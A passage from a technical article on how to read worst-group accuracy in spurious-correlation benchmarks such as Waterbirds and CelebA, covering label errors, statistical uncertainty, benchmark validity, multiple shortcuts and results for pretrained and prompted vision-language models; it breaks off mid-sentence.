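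The relevant uncertainty depends on the claim. A hospital that has already trained a classifier needs to know how well that particular network works, so it can ignore variation between random seeds. Someone who recommends a training method has to account for that variation, because the next user will get a different network.

### Errors in the Waterbirds labels

More test images would not fix errors in the labels. *MaskTune* (2022) reported and fixed two problems in Waterbirds, one with the background photographs and one with bird species mislabelled because of similar names. The mislabelled species are the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark, which are landbirds labelled as waterbirds. Each name contains "tern", which is also the name of a seabird, so a text search through the species names probably caused the mistake.

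Three of the 200 species are landbirds labelled as waterbirds. The dataset has about 59 photographs per species, so these make up roughly 180 of its 2,663 "waterbirds", or 7%. If they are spread evenly, they include about 43 of the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, and a classifier that recognised every bird correctly would score only about 93% on this group. A network could score higher by learning from the equally wrong training labels that a meadowlark counts as a waterbird. But the best published scores, such as 92.9% for DFR and 93.1% for ProME, are already at about this level, so further gains on the original labels may mean little.

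The corrected version of Waterbirds changes scores by more than most new methods do. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, group DRO scored 90.6% on the original dataset and 94.1% with corrected labels, while the paper's own method rose from 90.8% to 95.1%. Its lead over group DRO grew from 0.2 points to 1.0, still within the sampling error of a single score. A score of 94% on corrected Waterbirds is therefore not necessarily an improvement on 91% on the original.

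The background labels are uncertain too. In *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022) sorted the training images into clusters with similar colours and textures, then ran group DRO with these clusters instead of the official background labels. Worst-group accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 83.9% with the official labels. They suspect that some official labels are misleading, and show images labelled "land" with large areas of water and images labelled "water" that are full of vegetation or sand.

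The pictures are convincing, but the 1.4-point difference is not. Roburin and colleagues tested its significance across five training runs, which accounts for variation between seeds but not for the choice of test images. At these accuracies, the margin of error from the test sample is about 2.8 points for each score.

A wrong label can lower the score, because a classifier that correctly recognises a landbird labelled "waterbird" is marked wrong. An ambiguous background can raise it. A waterbird in a forest with a visible lake belongs to the minority group, but a classifier that relies on water may still get it right, which can make the shortcut look less harmful than it is.

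### A reporting procedure

A paper can make its worst-group score much easier to interpret with a few additions:

1. Besides the accuracy and size of every group, state which version of the dataset and its labels the experiments use.
2. Add a 95% interval to each accuracy. The Wilson interval works better than the simple margin for small groups and for accuracies near 100%. For 158 correct answers out of 180, it runs from 82.2% to 91.8%.
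3. Train with several seeds, and report the variation between runs separately from the sampling error.
4. State how many models and epochs competed for selection and how many validation examples the smallest group had. Use the test data only after the selection.
5. Compare methods on the same test images, and publish the individual predictions so that others can do so too.
6. With many groups, report a percentile or the mean of several low groups beside the minimum, and decide which one before seeing the results.

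The worst-group score also depends on how a paper combines its runs. Suppose two groups have accuracies of 80% and 90% in one run, and 90% and 80% in the next. The mean of the two runs' minimums is 80%, but the minimum of the two groups' means is 85%. The first figure is the worst-group accuracy a user can expect from one training run. The second indicates whether the method consistently does worse on a particular group, which it does not here.

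Paired comparisons are useful because most test images don't distinguish between two good methods. Suppose one method classifies 578 of the 642 waterbirds on land correctly and another classifies 591, a difference of 2.0 points. If the scores came from separate samples, the margin for the difference would be 3.1 points, so the second method's lead could easily be chance. But suppose only the first method was right on 10 of these images and only the second on 23. The methods agree on the rest, so the difference comes entirely from these 33 images. The margin is then 1.7 points, and the difference is statistically significant. If the methods have different worst groups, the tester can instead resample the images within each group, with replacement, and compute both methods' worst-group scores each time.

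Percentiles are most useful when there are many small groups. In Amazon-WILDS, a dataset of product reviews, Koh and colleagues treat each reviewer as a domain and report the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which about 90% of them meet or exceed. Noise still affects this percentile. If every reviewer had the same true accuracy, it would be about 1.3 standard errors too low, but unlike the bias of the minimum, this error would not grow with the number of reviewers. However, the percentile stays the same however badly the classifier does for the reviewers below it, so it is a poor replacement for the minimum on Waterbirds or CelebA, where there are only four groups and each was chosen for a reason.

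## Does a high worst-group score show that a model ignores spurious attributes?

A high worst-group score is some evidence that a model ignores spurious attributes, but not proof. A classifier can rely on a spurious attribute, such as the background, and still be accurate in every group. It can also do poorly on a group that is hard for other reasons, even if it ignores the background. Ye and colleagues state that worst-group accuracy will be high if a model does not exploit spurious attributes, which is often but not always true.

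### Being right in every group with help from the background

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simple linear classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature. Let $s_c$ be the strength of the evidence from the core feature and $s_j$ the strength of the evidence from spurious attribute *j*. If *F* is the set of attributes that suggest the wrong label in some group, the total evidence for the right label in that group is:

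$$M(F) = s_c + \sum_{j \notin F} s_j - \sum_{j \in F} s_j$$

The classifier gets the group right if this total is positive. In one version of the model, a feature that agrees with the label in a share *u* of training examples gains a strength of ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)).

Suppose that the shape of the bird agrees with the label 99% of the time and the background 95% of the time. Their strengths are 4.6 and 2.9. The total is 7.5 on the usual background and 1.7 on the unusual one, so the classifier is right in both cases. But changing the background moves the total by 5.9, so the classifier does use the background. In general, the classifier gets every group right if the core feature outweighs all the spurious attributes together.

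The evidence from the bird varies across real photographs. A small or blurred bird might contribute 2 instead of 4.6, and the background would then determine the prediction. Worst-group accuracy therefore reflects how often the background outweighs the bird, not how much weight the model gives the background.

Conversely, groups can differ a good deal in accuracy even without a usable shortcut. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) illustrates this with a dataset of animals and plants photographed in Asia and Europe, with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. The continent is the "spurious" attribute, but a linear classifier using the features of a pretrained network could not identify it better than chance. ERM's accuracy still had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across the four groups, about half of the 12.7 on Waterbirds.

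### Three tests for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues began with the practical problem that the best method depends on the benchmark. In the published SubpopBench results, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in contexts such as grass or water. Across methods, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated. Saturation doesn't explain this, because the methods' scores varied by similar amounts on both datasets (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points).

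They propose three tests that a benchmark should pass before anyone uses it to compare methods for spurious correlations:

1. ERM must fail. Its accuracy has to differ between groups, or there is no real worst group to improve.
2. Methods must differ. If they all have about the same worst-group accuracy, the benchmark can't help anyone choose.
3. Similar benchmarks must agree. Two benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly, and agreement should fall as the problems become less alike.

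The third test needs a measure of similarity. Mutual information between label and attribute won't do, because it depends only on how often the two occur together. A network that sees only shades of grey can't exploit a correlation with colour, however strong. Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained models on the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

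$X_{\text{wg}}$ and $Y_{\text{wg}}$ are the inputs and labels of that group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a model trained by ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same model trained with more weight on small groups. *K* is positive if reweighting makes the correct labels more probable. It is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.15 for MultiNLI. If these values are per-example averages in natural logarithms, as their size suggests, reweighting multiplies the typical probability of the correct label by about 11 on CelebA and 3.7 on Waterbirds, and lowers it slightly on MultiNLI.

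*K* changed as expected when Bell and colleagues altered the images. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, also has a *K* of 1.32.

The next table gives their results. The columns for the first two tests show standard deviations in percentage points, across groups for ERM and across methods for worst-group accuracy. The last column shows how much the correlation with other benchmarks' scores falls per unit of difference in *K*, so higher is better.

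| | *K* | ERM across groups | Across methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| **CheXpert** | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| **Waterbirds** | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| **Citybirds** | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| **CivilComments** | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| **Colored MNIST** | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| **Animals vs. Plants** | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
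| **MetaShift** | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| **ImageNetBG** | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| **MultiNLI** | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs for studying backgrounds, fails all three tests, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47, which helps to explain the original puzzle. The best method reached only 37.8% on its worst group, but the difficulty apparently does not come from a spurious correlation, so there is little reason to expect methods that do well on Waterbirds to do well on NICO++.

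Some of these pass/fail results are weaker than others. Bell and colleagues set no thresholds, and MetaShift passes the second test with a spread of 3.0 points while ImageNetBG fails with 2.2. The SubpopBench version of ImageNetBG also has no attribute labels, so it is unsurprising that methods designed to use groups perform alike on it.

The verdict on MultiNLI is the most doubtful. Bell and colleagues warn that values of *K* from BERT and from image networks are not comparable, but the third test compares MultiNLI mostly with image datasets. *K* also measures how much reweighting helps, which may differ from how much harm the correlation does. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helps on MultiNLI but equal sampling of the groups does not. A version of *K* based on group DRO correlated at 0.97 with the original across datasets, but MultiNLI could still be an exception.

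Reweighting also corrects class imbalance, which could raise *K* even if the model uses no shortcut. The Animals vs. Plants dataset is a useful control because it has the same class imbalance as Waterbirds, but its *K* is only 0.22. Most of the 1.32 for Waterbirds therefore seems to come from the backgrounds. CheXpert, whose classes are much more imbalanced, has no such control.

### Choosing a method by the closest *K*

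Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset should calculate its *K*, find the valid benchmark with the closest value and use the method that did best there. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. The alternatives were to use the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO, or over the valid ones, which was resampling the groups. The worst-group accuracies were:

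| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Method from closest benchmark | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | CheXpert | 87.4 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| **CheXpert** | Citybirds | 74.0 | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| **Citybirds** | Waterbirds | 88.5 | 88.2 | 89.5 |
| **Colored MNIST** | Waterbirds | 71.1 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| **MetaShift** | Colored MNIST | 72.3 | 80.0 | 75.9 |
| **NICO++** | MetaShift | 35.6 | 35.6 | 33.3 |
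| **Waterbirds** | Citybirds | 86.7 | 85.6 | 84.8 |
| **Dollar Street** | NICO++ | 59.3 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| **Mean** | | 71.8 | 72.3 | 71.5 |

The closest benchmark led to the best choice in five of eight cases. But one of the five is a tie, because both rules picked resampling for NICO++, and in the other four the lead over the next best choice is only 0.1 to 1.1 points. The rule lost 7.7 points on MetaShift, so resampling every time gives a higher mean. This comparison slightly favors resampling, which was chosen because it did well on some of these same datasets. The evidence for matching by *K* is therefore weak, though the idea that a benchmark should resemble the problem at hand is sound.

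The rule is also limited in practice because it requires group labels, and anyone who has them could instead compare a few candidate methods on their own validation data. Its answer also depends on the model, so a new architecture needs a new *K* for both the dataset and the benchmarks.

CelebA has the highest *K* and passes all three tests, but Bell and colleagues say firmly that nobody should use it for benchmarking. Its "gender" attribute is a binary judgement by an outside annotator, and they argue that building a task on it reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. This objection does not depend on how well the dataset measures robustness. Replacing CelebA would have a drawback, because many published comparisons rely on it, but several other benchmarks also pass the tests.

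### Changes inside a group

A worst-group score gives no guarantee if the examples within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tested this on CelebA by including only blond men without glasses in the training data and only blond men with glasses in the test data. The official group, blond men, stayed the same. The worst-group accuracies were:

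| Method | Original CelebA | With changed group |
|---|---|---|
| **Progressive data expansion (PDE)** | 91.0 ± 0.4 | 56.3 ± 11.2 |
| **Group DRO** | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 |
| **LISA** | 89.3 ± 1.1 | 60.6 ± 1.1 |
| **DFR on training data** | 80.7 ± 2.4 | 50.3 ± 3.5 |
| **The paper's own method** | 90.4 ± 0.3 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |

PDE, which starts training on balanced groups and gradually adds the rest of the data, had the highest score on the original dataset but lost 34.7 points. The paper's own method lost 18.3 points. During training, it shifts each example's internal features in the direction that most increases the loss, and allows larger shifts for smaller groups. Average accuracy hardly changed for any method, because blond men are rare.

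The size of the drop depends on how the minority group changes between training and testing. In the paper's Waterbirds experiment, the minority group contained waterfowl in training and seabirds at test time. PDE lost 5.9 points, LISA lost 10.1 and DFR lost only 1.0, while group DRO gained a point, probably because of the dataset's label errors. In a version of Colored MNIST with the minority digits rotated by 90 degrees at test time, LISA fell from 73.3% to 42.9%, but group DRO fell only from 73.1% to 65.9%.

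The glasses experiment is an extreme case. Among the men in its training data, only those who aren't blond wear glasses, so the change may have created a new shortcut from glasses to "not blond". If glasses counted as an attribute, blond men with glasses would be a group missing from training, so it is unfair to blame group DRO for failing on a shift that its group labels don't describe. But a user who saw only the original 89.3% would have no warning of the problem.

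### Shortcuts that nobody labelled

Most real images contain many attributes that a model could use as shortcuts. Ye and colleagues point to hospital tags, stripes and medical devices in a large collection of chest X-rays, none of which have group labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that the clean pairs of label and attribute in benchmarks are rare in practice, and that the available groups may miss the real source of a correlation.

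*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying what happens when a model can use two shortcuts. The classifier has to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car is pasted onto a city or country background, beside an object such as a fireplug or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently, so both fail to match it in only 0.25% of the images.

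The next table gives group DRO's results with labels for only the background and with labels for both attributes. The accuracies are calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report.

| | Training-weighted average | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 97.8% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| **Group DRO, background labels** | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
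| **Group DRO, both labels** | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

With only background labels, accuracy improved on cars with an unusual background but fell by 17 points on cars with an unusual object, and the gap between the latter accuracy and the average grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. With only object labels, the gap for cars with an unusual background grew from 15.4 to 31.4 points.

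Worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. With all eight groups labelled, the lowest accuracy is on cars where both attributes are unusual, and that accuracy rose. A tester with only background labels would also see an improvement, from about 56% to 66% on cars with an unusual background. Each of these figures is the mean of two columns in the table, because the test set is balanced.

Methods that infer the groups had similar trouble. After one pass through the data, an ERM model's predictions matched the background for 82.6% of validation images and the object for 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT relies on such a model's mistakes, so its results depend on when that model stops training. JTT had a background gap of 8.1 points and an object gap of 13.3 points when that model trained for one pass, and gaps of 23.3 and 5.3 points, respectively, when it trained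 for two.

Li and colleagues interpret the wider gaps as stronger reliance on the other shortcut. Under Alavi's formula, the gaps could also widen without any change in that reliance. Suppose that a bird's shape agrees with the label 85% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark on the photo 90%, which gives strengths of 1.7, 2.9 and 2.2. For a bird with the usual background and an unusual watermark, the total is 1.7 + 2.9 − 2.2 = 2.4, so the classifier is right. If training removes all reliance on the background but leaves reliance on the watermark unchanged, the total is 1.7 − 2.2 = −0.5, and the classifier is wrong because the background no longer offsets the watermark.

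Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with watermarks. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy over all combinations from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on birds with only an unusual watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst combination, even if other shortcuts remain, but it can lower accuracy for users whose images belong to other groups.

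*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders (2024)* concludes more broadly that this kind of evaluation mainly confirms that a model avoids known shortcuts, and does not assess whether the model uses features relevant to the task.

### Changing the attribute and nothing else

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier uses an attribute is to edit the attribute and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues did this with ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the validation images, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. None of the cartons in the original validation images had a watermark, and the network recognised only 48% of them. This hinted at the problem, but a low score on one class out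 of 1,000 could have many causes, and the edit was needed to identify the watermark as the cause.

Edits can also provide a guarantee. If a classifier is right about an image and an edit doesn't change its prediction, it is also right about the edited image. Its error rate on edited images is therefore at most its ordinary error rate plus the share of predictions that change. Some edits may accidentally damage the bird. If a share δ of them do, and Γ is the share of all edits that change the prediction, then:

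$$\text{error}_{\text{edited}} \;\le\; \text{error}_{\text{original}} + \frac{\Gamma}{1-\delta}$$

Dividing by 1 − δ covers the case where all the changed predictions came from good edits. The bound also assumes that the good edits are a representative sample of the images, and in practice it needs an allowance for sampling error. For Alavi's best classifiers on the watermarked birds, the bound was 7.8–8.9%, while the actual error was 1.6–1.8%.

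Measuring the change in the classifier's confidence is better than counting changed predictions. When Alavi gave a network eight redundant shortcuts, changing one rarely altered the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test based on the change in the network's output found all eight.

Waterbirds images can be edited exactly, but editing natural photographs requires an image generator, and generators are still unreliable for this. In Alavi's experiments, only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background, so an unchanged prediction after such an edit is weak evidence of robustness. Training on generated edits raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 80.0%, compared with 94.0% for exact edits, and didn't help on CelebA.

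### Controlled and natural test data

Generated images are more useful for building a benchmark from scratch, because researchers can discard the failed images. *Spawrious* has 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six locations, made with Stable Diffusion. A captioning model was used to remove images without a visible dog. Every breed has the same number of images, so a method can't improve its score just by balancing the classes, as it can on Waterbirds.

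In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own usual location in training. For example, 97% of the dachshunds in one training set and 87% in another are on mountains, and the rest are on a beach. In the test images, all the bulldogs are on mountains. In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share two locations, the other two breeds share two others, and the pairs swap locations in the test. These test combinations are absent from training, so Spawrious goes beyond subpopulation shift in the narrow sense, and its official score is ordinary test accuracy.

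With a ResNet-50, ERM averaged 70.2% over the six versions, and CORAL, the best method, averaged 77.5%. All methods scored 98–99% on images like the training data, but none reached 70% on the hardest many-to-many version. ERM tended to mistake bulldogs on mountains for dachshunds, as a classifier that relied on the location would.

Alavi also measured worst-group accuracy on the hardest versions, with each combination of breed and location as a group. Group DRO raised it from 55.1% to 80.1% on the one-to-one version, but only from 34.1% to 40.2% on the many-to-many version. This is probably because the one-to-one training data includes some dogs on the shared beach, which group DRO can emphasise, and the many-to-many data has no such exceptions.

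Controlled datasets can also isolate why a method fails. Joshi and colleagues compared methods on their two versions of one dataset, one with a spurious feature that networks learn quickly and one with a spurious feature they learn more slowly. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 63.5% on the fast version and 55.8% on the slow one, whereas balancing the known groups gave 64.4% and 69.9%. JTT therefore probably does worse on the slow version because minority examples are harder to find when the early model hasn't fully learned the shortcut.

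The main limitation of such datasets is that their designers choose the shortcut. Spawrious varies only the background, and its designers set the difficulty levels by trying out combinations on ERM. Natural data can reveal failures that nobody planned for, but it rarely identifies their cause. For example, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, Bell and colleagues found that worst-region accuracy was only about 59%, but *K* was low. They question whether methods for spurious correlations are the right way to improve image recognition outside the West.

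### The case for a narrow test

Despite these problems, a benchmark with one known shortcut is useful for comparing methods. Li and colleagues want researchers to stop assuming that data contains only one shortcut, but they also call Waterbirds a "useful simplified setting". Every method tested on it faces the same correlation, and a method that can't correct one known shortcut even with group labels is unlikely to correct several unknown ones.

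There is also some evidence that results carry over to closely related problems. When Bell and colleagues took the best method for Citybirds and used it on Waterbirds, it scored 0.3 points below the best method there. The best method for Waterbirds scored 2.0 points below the best on Citybirds. The datasets differ only in their backgrounds, so this is a modest kind of generalisation, but a comparison of methods needs it before any broader kind.

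A narrow test can be the right one for a particular application. If a hospital knows that its X-ray classifier might rely on the type of scanner, it can measure the harm directly by checking accuracy for each combination of scanner and diagnosis. The classifier doesn't need to ignore the scanner completely, as long as it is accurate enough in every group and the patients within each group stay similar. But to claim that the classifier uses only signs of disease, the hospital would need to test the other attributes too.

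## What does a worst-group score mean for large pretrained models?

For a prompted model, a worst-group score is still a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the tested groups, but it is weaker evidence of why the model fails. In the classic experiments, researchers fine-tune a ResNet-50 or BERT on the benchmark's skewed training set, so they know which groups were rare. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) still follows this procedure for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. A prompted model hasn't been trained on that set. Blond men, who are rare in CelebA, may be common in the data it did learn from, and outsiders usually can't count them.

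The worst group can therefore be an unexpected one. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, whether people in CelebA photographs had blond hair. It was right for 96.6% of blond men, a group on which ERM does badly. It did worst on non-blond women, the largest group in CelebA's training set, with 74.8% accuracy. Many of the photographs on which the model and the labels disagree show hair that people also find hard to classify, so the low score may partly reflect how the model separates blond from brown.

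Evaluators also can't calculate a training-weighted average when the training mixture is unknown. To report an average beside the worst-group score, they have to choose other weights, such as the group proportions expected in use.

### How pretraining raised scores

Pretraining matters even when a model does go through the skewed training set. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers (ViT-B), a common type of image network, from several sets of pretrained weights. These are the worst-group accuracies without group labels:

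| Pretraining data | Images | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet-1K** | 1.2 million | 49.4% | 81.2% | 40.4% | 71.5% |
| **ImageNet-21K** | 14 million | 69.9% | 88.9% | 47.5% | 71.3% |
| **SWAG** (Instagram, with hashtags) | 3.6 billion | 82.7% | 88.6% | 52.5% | 71.3% |
| **LAION-2B** (CLIP) | 2.3 billion | 45.2% | 78.4% | 49.2% | 69.7% |
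| **OpenAI's data** (CLIP) | 400 million | 26.5% | 77.4% | 42.2% | 70.4% |

In the first three rows, ERM gains 33 points on Waterbirds as the pretraining data grows. The CLIP rows don't fit this pattern despite their very large datasets, so the number of images can't be the only factor.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, report 92.6% on Waterbirds as their best result for a ViT trained by ERM with data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Unlike in standard ERM, every training batch had equal numbers from each group, and the method that scored 92.6% also blended pairs of images and weighted them by group size. With ordinary cropping and flipping, the same ViT reached 88.5% when pretrained on ImageNet-21K and 76.3% when pretrained on ImageNet-1K. A ResNet-50 gained only 2.2 points from the larger pretraining dataset. Group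 DRO also reached 92.6% with the ImageNet-21K weights, so good pretraining and group labels can help together.

One explanation is that larger and more varied pretraining data gives a network better core features. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that the finer labels in ImageNet-21K, which has 21,841 classes, reduce ambiguity. If this is right, the gain should also appear on photographs taken after the pretraining data was collected. The other explanation is that the test images resemble the pretraining data. Waterbirds uses public photographs, and a collection of billions of images may include some of them or very similar ones. If this explains the gain, it should shrink on new photographs, or for models pretrained without near-duplicates of the test images.

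Neither study ran these tests. The smaller gain on CheXpert fits both explanations, because Instagram photos neither show signs of lung disease nor look like X-rays. The DFR columns are more informative, because refitting the last layer with ImageNet-1K weights already gave 81.2% on Waterbirds. Better pretraining therefore seems to have made fine-tuning rely more on features that were largely there already.

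For text models, the evidence is mixed on whether pretraining on more data improves worst-group accuracy. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on much more text. In *UNMASK* (2026), ERM's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 62.1% with BERT and 71.3% with RoBERTa, but the worst group had only 87 examples, so the difference is eight sentence pairs. On CivilComments, Yang and colleagues found that RoBERTa did worse, at 61.0% compared with 65.6% for BERT.

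### Prompted models on Waterbirds

CLIP can also classify images zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning, by comparing an image with a short description of each class. The next table shows zero-shot accuracies on Waterbirds. The CLIP figures come from *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), and the others from Hosseini and colleagues, whose prompt listed the species that count as waterbirds.

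| | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP** | 88.3% | 70.1% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| **Qwen** | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| **LLaVA** | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| **Llama** | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

CLIP's worst-group score of 70.1% is far above the 26.5% that Yang and colleagues measured after fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP weights with ERM. The experiments may have used different versions of CLIP, but the gap suggests that fine-tuning on the skewed data caused much of the difference.

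All four models are less accurate on the unusual background for both kinds of bird. They could have learned to associate waterbirds with water from ordinary photographs, where the two often appear together. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the pasted images may confuse such models for other reasons. Pasting alone wouldn't explain why accuracy is lower on the unusual background, because the birds are pasted onto both backgrounds. But some of the lake photographs contain real ducks, which could explain some errors on landbirds, because the benchmark counts "waterbird" as wrong even when the image does contain one.

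Newer multimodal models don't always beat a small model trained with ERM. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares ERM with LLaVA-1.6 34B, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout. In five sets of worst-group results, the best of the four clearly beat ERM twice (96.9 against 91.8, and 91.3 against 84.2), roughly matched it twice and did worse once.

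### Groups based on a model's own shortcuts

If the groups in Waterbirds reflect a shortcut that researchers created, a fairer test of CLIP might use shortcuts that CLIP picked up by itself. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal for this purpose:

1. They collected recent photographs of animals from the nature website iNaturalist and removed unclear ones.
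2. They labelled the background of each photograph by hand.
3. They measured the zero-shot accuracy of one CLIP model on each combination of animal and background.
4. They kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 points. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The result has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Polar bears, for example, are easy on snow (97.6%) and hard on grass (70.9%). Some of the results for CLIP models, which had to choose among 1,000 classes, were:

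| Network | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ViT-B/32**, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| **ViT-B/32** | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| **ViT-L/14** | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| **ViT-L/14** | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| **ViT-L/14** | DataComp-1B, more carefully filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| **ViT-bigG/14**, the largest | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

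Larger networks and better-filtered data reduced the drop more than additional data did. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) measures zero-shot worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars and argues that scale alone will not solve the problem.

The 30.2-point drop is partly a result of selection, because the hard groups were chosen using the same model and photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore leave that model and its training data out of their comparisons of scale. The drops for other CLIP models are better evidence. The paper also reports that networks trained on ImageNet are less affected by these backgrounds, but this comparison favours them because the hard groups were chosen for CLIP's errors, not theirs.

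It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds can't be the only cause, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) adds that high accuracy doesn't prove that a model looks at the animal. For example, CLIP recognised 87.8% of the vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. These two groups differ in pose as well as background, since only the flying vultures show outspread wings.

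*MM-SpuBench* (2024) tests chatbots that accept images on photographs for which CLIP ranked the right class below several wrong ones. GPT-4V identified the likely source of confusion, such as background, lighting or relative size, and wrote 2,400 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4V also had the best zero-shot score, 80.9%, perhaps partly because it had written the questions. It scored 85.3% on questions about objects that often occur together and 67.6% on those about relative size. The benchmark groups questions by type of difficulty but has no matching images without the misleading cue, so these scores can't show how much the cue lowered accuracy.

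*SpurLens* includes that comparison. For each object, GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then finds the images in which each cue is most and least evident, and the tested model says whether it sees the object. This makes four groups, as in Waterbirds. The newest of the five models tested was Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026. Its accuracies, averaged over objects, were:

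| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet**, object present | 97.0% | 83.3% |
| **ImageNet**, object absent | 81.2% | 98.1% |
| **COCO** (everyday scenes), object present | 96.9% | 86.4% |
| **COCO**, object absent | 93.2% | 99.7% |

The model missed an object more often when its usual companion was absent, and falsely reported the object more often when the companion was present. For each object, Hosseini and colleagues keep the cue with the largest gap. This probably makes the gaps somewhat too large, although they exceeded those in a random baseline. We can't use the results to rank the models because the cues differ from model to model.

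Warning the model helped only in some cases. When the prompt named the strongest cue, Qwen2-VL's rate of false reports in images with that cue fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but Llama 3.2's hardly changed (11.0% to 10.3%). The warning also did not help Qwen2-VL recognise objects without their cues.

### Worst-group gains from better prompts

If a prompted model does badly on some group, the easiest remedy is a better prompt. Prompt optimisation automates the search by having a language model write variations of an instruction, then keeping those that score best on labelled examples. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) examines what the resulting worst-group gains measure.

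Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the candidate prompts. They ran several published optimisers, including APE, EvoPrompt and GEPA. Each tried its candidates on Gemma, continued from the best ones until its budget ran out, and chose a final prompt on validation data. Marchenko and Somov compared these final prompts with the original prompt on separate test data. They also included 11 variants of the original that differed from it only in how strict they were in doubtful cases.

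The tasks were to detect toxicity in CivilComments, contradictions in MultiNLI, and toxicity in six languages. The groups were identities, genres and languages, so they did not depend on the label. Each group's score was its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on the two labels. If $S_0$ is the original prompt and $S_1, \dots, S_N$ are the alternatives, the reported gain is:

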